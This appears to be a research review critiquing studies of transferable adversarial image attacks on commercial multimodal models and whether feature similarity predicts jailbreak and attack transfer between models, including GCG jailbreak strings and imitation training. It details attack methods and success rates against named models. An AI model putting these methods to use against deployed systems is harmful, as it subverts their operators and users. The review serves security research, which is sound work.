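Much of the gain on these 100 images may have come from FOA-Attack's second attempt, with five clusters instead of three. Jia and colleagues also tested shorter and longer sequences of attempts:

| Attack | Total time | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 90 min | 73% | 10% |
| FOA-Attack, 3 clusters | 113 min | 76% | 12% |
| FOA-Attack, 3 then 5 | 217 min | 81% | 16% |
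| FOA-Attack, 3, 5, then 8 | 315 min | 83% | 17% |
| FOA-Attack, 3, 5, 8, then 10 | 410 min | 84% | 18% |

With one run each, FOA-Attack leads M-Attack by 3 points on GPT-4o. The other 5 points of the lead come from FOA-Attack's second run, and M-Attack was run only once. M-Attack's crops are random, so a second run would have produced different adversarial images and probably succeeded in some cases where the first failed. FOA-Attack's second run succeeded in 5 of the 24 cases where its first failed. If a second run of M-Attack succeeded in the same share of its 27 failures, it would reach about 79%, 2 points behind FOA-Attack.

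The single run also casts doubt on the ablation. With patch matching and one attempt, FOA-Attack scores 76% on GPT-4o and 12% on Claude 3.5, the same as the version without patch matching. That version probably had only one attempt, since the number of clusters is meaningless without patch matching. If so, the 5-point drop measures the loss of the second attempt, and a single round of transport with three clusters added nothing measurable. If that version did get a second attempt, the 5 points are due to patch matching, subject to sampling error. Jia and colleagues don't say how many attempts it had.

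The appendix doesn't make clear how the attack detects a failure either, because the full algorithm has one loop of steps and no test for failure. The running times suggest that nearly every image went through a second run. That run took 104 minutes, whereas rerunning only the 24 images that failed on GPT-4o would have taken about 27.

Jia and colleagues may have rerun everything and counted a success if either version worked, or they may have rerun the 88 images that had failed on Claude 3.5. Both procedures would use a victim model's answers to select among candidates, which pure transfer doesn't allow. A test on the surrogates that almost every image failed would also fit the times, and pure transfer would allow it.

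### A smaller lead in later comparisons

Several teams have since compared FOA-Attack and M-Attack directly, and the gap between them has narrowed. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested both on six commercial models with 1,000 image pairs. The team includes FOA-Attack's first author, so it had no obvious reason to understate FOA-Attack's results. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), by the team that developed M-Attack, tested both on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 100 pairs.

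| Comparison | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOA-Attack paper, GPT-4o | 60% | 75% | 15 |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o | 68% | 71% | 3 |
| Same study, average of six commercial models | 43% | 48% | 5 |
| IAU-FOA paper, average of six commercial models | 35% | 40% | 5 |
| M-Attack-V2 paper, average of three commercial models | 55% | 59% | 4 |

In Wang and colleagues' test, the lead is small but consistent, ranging from 2.7 to 6.5 points across all six models. The differences on the newest models are between 2 and 5 points on 100 pairs, which is well within sampling error. On GPT-6 Astra, M-Attack is slightly ahead, by 51% to 47%, when the measure is at least one matching keyword.

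Two of these comparisons test GPT-4o, but the leads are very different. Wang and colleagues used the same five surrogates as IAU-FOA, which add InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 to three CLIP encoders. M-Attack did better in their test than in the original experiment, while FOA-Attack did slightly worse. The surrogates may have caused this, but the prompts also differed, and OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o in the meantime. Still, more varied surrogates should reduce overfitting to any one of them. Patch matching was meant to solve the same problem, so it may help less when the surrogates are more varied.

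The later comparison probably also includes FOA-Attack's second attempt. Wang and colleagues measured 105 seconds per image for M-Attack and 245 for FOA-Attack, and attributed the extra time to transport. But in the FOA-Attack paper's timings, a single run with transport takes only about a quarter longer than M-Attack, while two runs take 2.4 times as long. The ratio of 2.3 in Wang and colleagues' measurements therefore suggests two runs. If so, some of even the 3-to-6-point lead may come from the second attempt.

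### IAU-FOA and its rivals

The 2026 extension has a much larger lead to explain. Jia and colleagues tested IAU-FOA on six commercial models with 1,000 image pairs. All the attacks in the next table used the same five surrogates, pixel limit and number of steps:

| Victim | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5% | 35.0% | 45.4% | 45.3% | 69.6% |
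| GPT-5.4 | 21.9% | 29.6% | 38.3% | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.9% | 34.0% | 52.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 31.2% | 34.2% | 50.6% | 67.5% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.5% | 47.4% | 63.0% | 62.1% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.5% | 58.1% | 72.3% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Average | 34.8% | 39.7% | 53.7% | 58.9% | 75.0% |

Tests added in August 2026 covered five newer models. IAU-FOA averaged 66.7% on them, compared with 45.2% for MPCAttack, which combines features from several kinds of surrogate, and 41.7% for M-Attack-V2. IAU-FOA's rates ranged from 55.7% on GPT-5.6-Luna to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

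M-Attack-V2 is a useful comparison because it uses neither patch features nor optimal transport. Like M-Attack, it matches global features of random crops. Zhao and colleagues found that M-Attack's crops made the gradient, the direction in which the attack changes the pixels, very inconsistent. Gradients from consecutive steps were nearly at right angles, even where the crops overlapped. M-Attack-V2 therefore averages the gradient over ten crops per step. It also matches two additional images that resemble the target.

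These changes gave M-Attack-V2 a 14-point lead over FOA-Attack in Jia and colleagues' own comparison. Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap on the newest models. M-Attack-V2 reached 60% on GPT-6 Astra, 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 44%, 45% and 87% for FOA-Attack. Adding InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 as surrogates raised M-Attack-V2 to 73%, 75% and 99%. MPCAttack, which also uses those two models, reached 48%, 38% and 98%. So better gradients and better surrogates have each improved transfer by more than FOA-Attack's lead over M-Attack. Zhao and colleagues did not test IAU-FOA, so it is unknown whether its advantage over M-Attack-V2 holds on these models.

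### Which image pairs succeed

Jia and colleagues ran the IAU-FOA ablations on 100 pairs, which were easier to attack than the full set of 1,000. IAU-FOA succeeded on 85.5% of attempts on the 100 pairs and 75.0% on the full set. The corresponding rates were 69.0% and 58.9% for MPCAttack, and 63.8% and 53.7% for M-Attack-V2. Because all three attacks had success rates about 10 points higher on the 100 pairs, the ablation rates are comparable only with one another.

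The team also chose IAU-FOA's settings by testing 100 pairs on the same six commercial models, which an attacker limited to pure transfer couldn't do. This tuning might have exaggerated IAU-FOA's advantage over rivals whose settings came from earlier papers. There is little sign that it did, since IAU-FOA leads MPCAttack by 16.5 points on the 100 pairs and 16.1 points on the full set.

Some pairs may be easy to attack because the source and target are already alike. If the photograph of the dog already contains part of a street market, the attack has less to change. To test this, Jia and colleagues compared the CLIP similarity of the unaltered source and target between successful and failed attacks. The average was slightly higher for successes, at 0.475 versus 0.466 for failures on the commercial models and 0.474 versus 0.466 on six open models.

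Successful pairs were more similar on all 12 models, but the difference was never more than 0.015. All 12 models also received the same pairs, so their agreement is not 12 separate confirmations. The comparison groups pairs by outcome after the fact, and Jia and colleagues present it only as a description. It does suggest that IAU-FOA's high success rate doesn't depend on choosing targets that resemble the source. (The measure compares two images within one model, so it has no bearing on whether similar models share adversarial examples.)

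### What the IAU-FOA ablation removes

| Version | Average success on six commercial models |
|---|---|
| Full IAU-FOA | 85.5% |
| Balanced transport (fixed masses) | 81.2% |
| Equal weights for the surrogates | 80.0% |
| Without patch matching | 69.2% |
| Without changes of brightness and tint | 67.5% |

Removing patch matching lowers the success rate by 16.3 points, or 98 successes out of 600 attempts. All six models were tested on the same 100 pairs, so these are fewer than 600 independent trials. But even if each pair had produced the same result on all six models, the margin of error would be about 11 points, which is smaller than the drop. IAU-FOA also makes no second attempt. This result is much better evidence for patch matching than the FOA-Attack ablation.

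The results don't show that patch matching alone accounts for IAU-FOA's lead. Without the changes to brightness and tint, the attack drops to 67.5%, slightly below MPCAttack's 69.0%, even though it still uses adaptive transport. Much of the lost benefit isn't specific to brightness and tint, since the attack reached 81.8% when Jia and colleagues substituted Admix, an older method that mixes small amounts of other images into each copy. Admix also used five copies per step, so averaging over them may explain part of the gain, much as it does in M-Attack-V2. No version omits both the augmentation and the patch matching, so the ablation can't show whether their benefits add up or overlap.

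Adaptive transport has weaker evidence behind it. It beats balanced transport by 4.3 points overall and leads on all six models, but its smallest lead, on Gemini 3.5 Flash, is 1 point. The margin of error is between 4 and 10 points, depending on how much the models' failures overlap, although comparing outcomes pair by pair would narrow it.

Changing other settings also moved the average by several points with no clear pattern. The average was 82.2% with six clusters, 79.3% with eight, 85.5% with ten, and about 83% with more. It was 85.5% after 300 steps, 82.5% after 400, and 84.5% after 500. Some of this variation is probably noise, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to slightly overstate true performance. Jia and colleagues chose ten clusters because the full attack did best with ten, but they didn't search separately for the best number for balanced transport, so part of the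 4.3 points may reflect that choice.

The weighting of the surrogates gives a similar impression. Equal weights scored 80.0%, random weights 81.7%, and the paper's rule 85.5%. Random weights contain no information about the encoders, so their small advantage over equal weights must come from either the variation in weights or chance.

A further test on three of the commercial models separates relaxed masses from the confidence rule:

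| Treatment of patches | Average success |
|---|---|
| No patch matching | 70.3% |
| Balanced transport | 82.3% |
| Unbalanced transport, equal relaxation | 82.0% |
| Unbalanced transport, relaxation by confidence | 86.0% |

Relaxing all the masses equally made almost no difference. Balanced and plain unbalanced transport had identical rates on two models and differed by one image on the third. This counts somewhat against Jia and colleagues' explanation that forced matches pull the image towards quirks of the surrogate. In the earlier grass-patch example, equal relaxation cut the weight on the bad match from 50% to 16%. If forced matches did much damage in practice, such a reduction should help at least a little.

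The explanation could still hold if equal relaxation discards useful matches along with bad ones, and the confidence rule separates them better. Jia and colleagues' results are consistent with this, but the only support for it is the 4-point difference between balanced and confidence-based transport, which is subject to all the uncertainty just described.

### Patch matching without transport

The version without patch matching removes the patch features altogether, so it measures the value of matching patches. Jia and colleagues tried no pairing rule other than transport, and neither paper reports a version that keeps the clusters but pairs them differently. The data so far therefore support patch matching better than they support transport.

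The two obvious substitutes for optimal-transport matching are uniform matching and nearest-neighbour matching. Uniform matching should do worse than transport if the assumptions of Theorem 1 hold, but Jia and colleagues didn't test this prediction. Nearest-neighbour matching would pair each adversarial cluster with the target cluster it most resembles.

The theorem gives no reason to prefer transport to nearest neighbours. Its first assumption implies that each adversarial cluster's correct partner is also its nearest, so nearest-neighbour matching finds every correct pair, while smoothed transport always puts a little weight on wrong ones. Transport has an advantage only when the assumption fails, for example when several clusters from the dog photograph all most closely resemble the same market stall. Nearest-neighbour matching would then leave the rest of the market unmatched, whereas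 balanced transport gives every target cluster a fixed share of the matching weight. Whether this matters depends on how often clusters have the same nearest partner, which anyone with the surrogates could count.

The closest substitute is PRAF-Attack, from Wang and colleagues, which compares each patch of the adversarial image with the patch in the same position in the target, then keeps the 60% of patches that match best. It never searches for a better match elsewhere in the target. If the upper left of the dog photograph is grass and the upper left of the market is an awning, the attack compares grass with awning or discards the patch. Yet PRAF-Attack succeeded on 92.5% of image pairs on GPT-4o, 60.8% on GPT-5.4 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7, compared with 71.2%, 27.6% and 59.1% for FOA-Attack in the same test.

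PRAF-Attack also matches features from earlier layers of the encoder and starts from a coarse version of the target, so comparing it with FOA-Attack does not isolate the effect of the pairing rule. In an ablation on 100 pairs and five models, its average fell from 81.4% to 76.2% without patch selection, and to 62.8% without layer selection. Most of its advantage over FOA-Attack may therefore not come from how it pairs patches.

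PRAF-Attack and IAU-FOA come from different papers, but their results on GPT-5.4 can be compared cautiously. Both papers used the same five surrogates and 1,000 pairs, and their results for M-Attack, FOA-Attack, M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack agree to within 2 points. IAU-FOA, the best attack that uses transport, scored 67.2%, while PRAF-Attack, which doesn't use it, scored 60.8%. The gap of about 6 points could easily come from IAU-FOA's changes of brightness and tint, which accounted for 31 points on this victim in the ablation.

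Several recent attacks share a different feature: they favour patches that already match the target fairly well. PRAF-Attack drops the 40% that match worst, and IAU-FOA lets poorly matching patches lose mass. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) describes an attack that seeks one pattern of changes for many photographs. It uses transport too, but gives more mass to the patch features that best match the target, on the grounds that treating all patches equally is unreliable.

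Balanced transport gives every cluster the same mass and still beats no patch matching by 12 points, so patch selection can't be the whole explanation. An experiment could test the pairing rule separately by running IAU-FOA with the same ten clusters and augmentation, replacing only the transport plan with uniform or nearest-neighbour weights. A success rate near the 81% of balanced transport would mean that the pairing rule hardly matters, while a fall towards the 69% of the version without patches would mean that transport accounts for most of the gain.

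## Do models with similar features share more adversarial examples?

Several teams have tested whether the similarity of two models on ordinary inputs predicts how well adversarial examples transfer between them. They worked mostly with language models and image classifiers, and their results conflict. This is partly because they measured similarity in different ways, and two models can be identical by one measure and unrelated by another.

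### Four measures of similarity

Paired cosine similarity is the simplest measure of how similar two models' features are. A researcher gives both models the same inputs, takes the cosine similarity of the two feature vectors for each input, and averages the results. This requires the vectors to have the same number of dimensions, and each dimension to represent the same thing in both models. Training two networks separately does nothing to ensure the second condition.

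Linear CKA avoids the problem by comparing relations between inputs. For each model, the researcher subtracts the average vector from every input's vector and then writes the inner product of every pair of inputs into a table. With K for the first model's table and L for the second's, the score is:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

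CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables. The models' vectors can have different lengths because each table has one row and one column per input.

Suppose model A has two-dimensional features, and model B has the same features rotated by 90 degrees:

| Picture | Features in A | Features in B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Wolf | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Street market | (−3, −2) | (2, −3) |

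Every vector in A is at right angles to its partner in B, so the paired cosine is 0. But the inner products between pictures are the same in A and B. For example, the inner product of dog and wolf is 2·1 + 1·1 = 3 in A and (−1)·(−1) + 2·1 = 3 in B. Since the two tables of inner products are identical, CKA is 1.

CKA predicts transfer better than paired cosine in this case. If B were a rotated copy of A on every possible image, any pixel change that moved the dog's vector onto the market's in A would do the same in B, so transfer would be perfect even with a paired cosine of 0.

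Mutual nearest neighbours is a coarser measure. For each input, the researcher lists the k closest other inputs in each model, then divides the number of neighbour relations found in both models by the number found in either. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) ranks the distances between all pairs of inputs within each model and calculates how well the two rankings agree.

To see how the measures differ, suppose B is not rotated, but gives the dog the wolf's vector and the wolf the dog's:

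| Measure | B is A rotated | B exchanges dog and wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Paired cosine | 0 | 0.97 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.93 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (k = 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| RSA (cosine distances) | 1 | 0.5 |

CKA barely registers the exchange, because the large contrast between the animals and the market dominates both tables. Two models can therefore have a CKA near 1 and still disagree about fine distinctions. Mutual nearest neighbours picks up such disagreements but ignores how far apart things are. If B only moved the market ten times as far away, the score would stay at 1. RSA keeps the order of the distances and ignores their size. (With three pictures, these two measures can take only a few values, so the scores of 0.5 are crude.)

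None of the four measures reflects how features change when the pixels change slightly. Two models can arrange the features of ordinary pictures identically and still differ in how those features shift under the same adversarial change, so even a perfect score doesn't guarantee transfer.

### Jailbreaks and imitation in language models

The most favourable evidence comes from text-only language models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests its developers trained it to refuse. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts ten times, and a language model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. A prompt's strength on a model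 is the average of its ten scores, and the prompt counts as successful if the highest score exceeds 0.5.

To measure similarity, the team gave the models 10,000 harmless instructions and compared each instruction's 100 nearest neighbours between models. They took the features from a layer 80% of the way through each model because that depth predicted transfer best, so the measure was partly fitted to the outcome it was supposed to predict.

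Their transfer score for a pair of models compares two randomly chosen prompts, one that worked on the second model and one that failed on it. The score is the chance that the successful prompt had been stronger on the first model. Guessing gives 0.5, and 1 is perfect. They averaged the scores for the two directions. No highly similar pair had a low score, although some dissimilar pairs had high ones. On this evidence, similarity is enough for transfer but not necessary.

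The score measures whether prompts rank in the same order on both models, not how often they succeed. It is still high if only a handful of prompts work on the second model, as long as they were the strongest on the first. Most of the prompts came from a fixed benchmark and were not computed on the first model, so the study mainly tests whether two models have the same weaknesses.

The relation was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. But only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives 15 distinct pairs. Three of the six are successive versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and these closely related models could account for much of the trend.

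Angell and colleagues also tested causation by making models more similar and checking whether transfer improved. They trained a student model to imitate a teacher model on 52,000 harmless instructions. The training data excluded the teacher's answers to harmful requests and included the student's own refusals so that the student would keep refusing. They did this for three pairs of models, each from two different families. With Gemma-2 27B as teacher and Qwen-2.5 14B as student, the overlap of neighbours rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In the other two pairs, it rose by 0.10 to 0.12.

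Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher, for all three pairs and at every threshold for "strong". New attacks computed on the trained student also transferred better than attacks computed on the original student.

This is good evidence that imitation improves transfer, but imitation brings the student's answers closer to the teacher's as well as changing its features, and the change in behaviour could also help an attack transfer. In the test with existing jailbreaks, there is a further complication because the team counted only the prompts that were strong on the student at each stage of training. If training made the student harder to jailbreak, only the more powerful prompts would still qualify, and these might do better on any target. A useful control would be to train the student on a third model's answers and check whether transfer to the original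 target rises by as much.

Similarity rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, while transfer followed a somewhat different pattern. Angell and colleagues think the patterns differ because they measured similarity at a single layer. That may be right, but similarity and transfer still appear less closely linked than the before-and-after comparison suggests.

### A correlation that changes sign

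*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026), which mainly proposes a defence, tested a larger set of computed attacks. It compared 20 text-only language models using GCG, an attack that adds a short string of seemingly random tokens to a harmful request and adjusts them until the surrogate complies. The researchers computed strings for 100 requests on each model and tried them on the others. They measured similarity on harmful prompts at each model's middle layer.

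The team then calculated a rank correlation between similarity and transfer. It is +1 if the most similar pairs always have the most transfer, and −1 if they always have the least. They did this separately for pairs within a family of models and pairs from different families:

| Measure | Within families | Across families |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | +0.910 | −0.336 |
| RSA | +0.739 | −0.685 |
| Variance explained | +0.722 | −0.509 |
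| Distance ratio | +0.571 | −0.298 |

Variance explained is the share of the variation in one model's features that a linear formula can predict from the other model's features. The distance ratio compares how clearly the two models separate harmful from harmless prompts.

Wertheizer and colleagues base their argument on the left column. But the values in the right column are negative for all four measures, and if similarity caused transfer in general, they should be positive or at worst near zero.

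The likely explanation is that, in these data, transfer depends far more on the victim than on the source. NeuralChat, a model in the Mistral family, gave in to between 60% and 82% of attacks from every source. Llama-3 never gave in to more than 1%. Averaging the paper's full table of transfer rates by family gives:

| Source of the attack | Victims in the Mistral family | Victims in the Llama family |
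|---|---|---|
| Mistral family | 49% | 9% |
| Llama family | 43% | 8% |

Averages are 35 to 40 points higher for Mistral victims than for Llama victims. Using a source from the victim's own family raises the average by 6 points for Mistral victims and makes no difference for Llama victims. These averages exclude attacks on the source itself, one missing entry, and Hermes-2, which the correlations also exclude.

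The within-family correlation of +0.910 rests on 26 pairs, of which 15 are from the Mistral family, ten are from the Llama family, and one consists of Qwen and Yi. In the Mistral family, every pair's CKA rounds to 1.00, and transfer averaged over both directions is at least 29%. Among the other 11 pairs, CKA is as low as 0.92 and transfer never exceeds 19%. Labelling each pair only as "Mistral" or "not Mistral" gives a rank correlation of 0.86 with transfer. Most of the within-family correlation could therefore arise because the family with the most uniform features is also the easiest to jailbreak.

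The same imbalance produces the negative correlations. By RSA, the Llama-family models are fairly similar to Qwen and Yi, with scores from 0.72 to 0.84, but most of these models are hard to attack, so transfer between them averages only 8%. The Mistral-family models resemble neither group, with scores from 0.08 to 0.14, but they are vulnerable, so transfer between them and the other models averages 27%. This difference between the two sets of pairs is enough to give a correlation of −0.63, close to the reported −0.685.

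A relation can reverse in this way when a third factor differs between groups, which here is how easily the victim model is fooled. The similarity score partly indicates which group a pair belongs to, so the correlation also reflects other differences between the groups.

A fairer test would keep the victim fixed and compare sources. On this test, one pair in the table supports the similarity explanation. Starling and OpenChat are near-duplicates by RSA, with a score of 1.00 to two decimals. Attacks from OpenChat succeeded on Starling 78% of the time, and attacks from Starling succeeded on OpenChat 73% of the time. No other source exceeded 58% on Starling or 57% on OpenChat. But the second most successful source on OpenChat was Llama-2, whose RSA with OpenChat is only about 0.1. Near-duplicates seem to share more attacks, but smaller degrees of similarity have little visible effect.

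Excluding Hermes-2 also raised the headline correlation, which is +0.783 with the model included. Wertheizer and colleagues left it out because attacks built on closely related models mostly failed against it, although attacks built on Hermes-2 worked against them. That reason is hard to justify, because a similar model that resists transfer would count against the explanation.

They also placed Baichuan2 in the Llama family because of its features, although it doesn't descend from Llama. But its RSA score with Yi is 0.84, while its highest score with any member of the Llama family is 0.81. Assigning it to a different family would move several pairs from one column of the correlation table to the other.

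The measures also give conflicting results. For Gemma and Phi-2, CKA is 0.02 and RSA is 0.14, but variance explained is 97%. Variance explained is at least 91% for every pair of the 20 models, so it barely distinguishes one pair from another. A linear map with thousands of parameters can fit a small set of prompts almost regardless of what the features represent.

### Image classifiers

An image classifier is a simpler target than a language model because it assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) compared 20 convolutional classifiers, from the small AlexNet to much deeper designs such as DenseNet and RegNet. They tried 14 attack variants between every pair.

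Several kinds of correlation were used to test, for each source network and attack, whether victims more similar to the source were also more affected. There were signs of a relation for AlexNet, the VGG networks and the DenseNets, but none for the ResNets and RegNets. No attack had a consistent correlation across all the networks. Even the signs of a relation may mean little. For example, the success rates of attacks from AlexNet varied by no more than 7 points across victims.

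This is weaker evidence against the similarity explanation than it may seem, because the similarity scores vary little, from 0.32 to 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Klause and Bunzel computed CKA between every layer of one network and every layer of the other, then averaged the scores. The average therefore mixes sensible comparisons with odd ones, such as an edge detector in one network against the final layer of another. They also tried comparing only layers at similar depths, which widened the range to between 0.40 and 0.75, but the results were much the same.

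They then trained a decision tree, which predicts a number through a series of yes-or-no splits. For the Carlini-Wagner attacks, which look for the smallest change that fools the source, the tree's predictions were within 1 percentage point of the true transfer rate in 71% of untargeted cases and 91% of targeted ones. For black-box attacks, which use only the source's outputs, the figures were 74% and 96%. For all attacks together, the figures were 4% and 8%.

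The tree did well on attacks whose transfer rates vary little, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. It still beat always predicting the average, which was within 1 point only about a fifth of the time for targeted attacks of these two kinds. But the similarity score may not explain the tree's accuracy. The tree also received the number of layers in each network, and most of the networks differ in depth, so the layer counts almost identify the networks. Klause and Bunzel tested on a random fifth of the pairs, so the tree had usually seen the same victim in other pairs. It could learn that transfer rates are low for SqueezeNet and high for RegNet without using similarity at all. They don't report a tree trained without the similarity score, which would have shown whether similarity helped.

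There is also a problem with the success rates. Klause and Bunzel report that attacks succeeded about 87% of the time on the network they were computed on, and that most kinds succeeded over 90% of the time on other networks, but attacks normally become less effective when they transfer. The paper doesn't define success, and it lists 75% in the text as the lowest rate for an untargeted attack called PGD but 46% in a table as the average for the same attack.

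Perhaps they counted every wrong answer as a success, including pictures the victim would have got wrong anyway. But then the least accurate networks should have the highest rates, and AlexNet and SqueezeNet have the lowest. Another possibility is that the figures for transferred attacks are the wrong way round and give the share of pictures that the victim still classified correctly. That would fit several oddities in the results:

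| Attack | Reported transfer success, untargeted | Reported transfer success, targeted |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46% | 75% |
| FGSM | 64% | 83% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L2) | 93% | 93% |

Targeted attacks usually transfer less well than untargeted ones, and very small changes usually transfer less well than changes that use the whole pixel limit, as PGD's do. The table shows the opposite in both cases. The numbers would look ordinary if they were accuracies, and the constant 87% might be the networks' accuracy on unaltered pictures. If this conjecture is right, there would still be no consistent correlation, because Klause and Bunzel compared the sizes of the correlations and ignored their signs.

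Cox and Bunzel (2025) build on these results in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*. They recommend that organisations test a model before release with attacks from more than two surrogates, including at least one with a high CKA to the model and at least one with a low CKA. They suggest thresholds of about 0.55 for high and 0.35 for low. They reason that similar models have overlapping sets of adversarial examples, so a mix of surrogates should cover more of the possible attacks.

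Cox and Bunzel ran no new experiment. They cite the earlier study as demonstrating that CKA scores can estimate black-box success rates, but the decision tree does not support a claim that strong. The thresholds are about two standard deviations from the average in that study, so few pairs of networks would qualify. Testing with varied surrogates is sensible, but the CKA score is a doubtful guide to how much risk the test has covered.

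### Multimodal models

Results on multimodal models bear most directly on this question, but the experiments below don't include feature similarity scores. They can only show whether transfer correlates with obvious proxies for similarity, such as shared architecture or training.

In 2023 and 2024, many studies used the same four image-text models. ALBEF and TCL have the same architecture but somewhat different training. The other two are CLIP models, one with a vision transformer, which processes images as patches, and one with a convolutional network. When Han and colleagues tested OT-Attack on these four models, attacks transferred between ALBEF and TCL more easily than from either to the CLIP models, which fits the similarity explanation. But attacks computed on the CLIP transformer worked much better on the convolutional CLIP model than on ALBEF or TCL, even though those two also have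 vision transformers.

In that case, shared training seems to have mattered more than shared architecture. The comparison is confounded, however, because OT-Attack changes the captions as well as the image, and the changed captions can transfer by themselves. The four models may also differ in how easily any attack disrupts them, the same problem that made the correlations for language models misleading.

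Later work attacks the encoders of full MLLMs. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, push an image's patch features away from their original values, with no target image. They computed attacks on the CLIP encoder ViT-L/14 and on TeCoA and FARE, two versions of it that other researchers had trained to resist adversarial images. They then measured the quality of the captions that several MLLMs wrote, using a score that rises with the overlap between a caption and human captions. Lower scores mean a more successful attack:

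| Encoder attacked | LLaVA with CLIP | LLaVA with FARE | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 102.4 | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 100.4 | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.1 | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 48.6 | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

The pixel limit was 8/255 for the two LLaVA columns and 16/255 for the others. Even at the larger limit, attacks on ordinary CLIP lowered the scores of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL by only 5 to 6%. Qwen-VL's encoder is a large CLIP model, so a shared family name did not predict whether attacks would transfer. The scores of MiniGPT-4, which uses the encoder from BLIP-2, fell by 43%.

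In the two LLaVA columns, an attack on CLIP barely affected LLaVA with FARE, while an attack on FARE cut the score of LLaVA with CLIP by two thirds. A symmetric similarity measure cannot explain this difference by itself, because it gives CLIP and FARE the same score in either order. Paired cosine, CKA, mutual nearest neighbours and RSA are all symmetric.

The attack on TeCoA also lowered the score of LLaVA with FARE more than the attack on FARE itself did, to 25.1 rather than 48.6. No model is more similar to FARE than FARE itself, so something about the attack or its source must matter besides similarity. Mei and colleagues suggest that resistant encoders force an attack to make larger and more meaningful changes to the features. The interchangeable encoders in the earlier LLaVA experiment were all attack-resistant, and their similarity may not have been enough for attacks to transfer between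 them without that resistance.

Commercial models offer one more piece of evidence. In the FOA-Attack paper, Jia and colleagues ran the older AttackVLM with one surrogate at a time, on 1,000 images per victim. The third surrogate in the table, ViT-g/14, is a larger CLIP encoder trained on the public LAION dataset:

| Victim | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-g/14 (LAION) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.2% | 5.3% | 39.7% |
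| GPT-4.1 | 17.5% | 6.4% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 7.0% | 2.6% | 28.9% |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.1% | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.2% | 7.3% | 1.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B (open) | 27.7% | 9.5% | 47.1% |

The LAION encoder is the best surrogate for GPT-4o and ViT-B/32 is the worst, but ViT-B/32 is the best on both Claude models. Success rates on Claude are low, but the gap of 48 successes to 3 on Claude 3.5 is too large to be chance. If success depended only on how vulnerable the victim is and how good the surrogate is in general, the three surrogates would rank in the same order on every victim. Success must therefore also depend on the particular pair of models, as the similarity explanation predicts.

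Patch size, rather than similarity of features, may explain this. ViT-B/32 cuts an image into larger patches than the other two encoders, and Claude may resize or divide images in a way that favours changes on that scale. The LLaVA result makes this more plausible. LLaVA's encoder comes from OpenAI, like ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, but it has the same 14-by-14-pixel patches as the LAION encoder. The LAION encoder was the better surrogate for LLaVA, although its size may also have helped.

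The pattern is also uncertain. In the keyword test by Jia and colleagues, AttackVLM got at least one keyword into GPT-4o's answer 9% of the time with ViT-B/16, 8% with ViT-B/32 and 7% with the LAION encoder. If the LAION attack made GPT-4o describe the target's subject in 40% of cases, far more than 7% of the answers should contain a keyword. The results probably differ, again, because the implementations of AttackVLM differ. If the keyword test is right, the three surrogates perform about equally on each of the commercial models, and there is no pattern to explain.

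## Which layers and features carry an attack from one model to another?

A similarity score for two whole models predicts transfer poorly, but the models might still share the particular features an attack relies on. In 2026, several teams proposed versions of the idea that an adversarial image transfers when it relies on features that many encoders compute, and fails to transfer when it relies on quirks of the surrogate. They disagree about where the shared features are, and the candidates include certain layers, fine or coarse detail, whatever differently trained encoders have in common, and certain regions of the picture.

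Each team also built an attack based on its version of the explanation. Most of these attacks work better than older ones, but that is weak evidence for the explanation unless an experiment changes only the supposedly shared property.

### The layers before the last

An encoder computes its features in a sequence of layers, and most feature-matching attacks use only the output of the last one. Nie and colleagues, who developed O-Attack, tested whether models are most alike at the last layer. They gave 1,000 captioned photographs from MSCOCO to two CLIP surrogates, ViT-B/16 and ViT-g/14, and to two open victims, LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5. They used CKA to compare how the last five layers of each model arrange the photographs. Some pairs of slightly earlier layers were more similar than the final layers, as with ViT-g/14 and InternVL-3.5.

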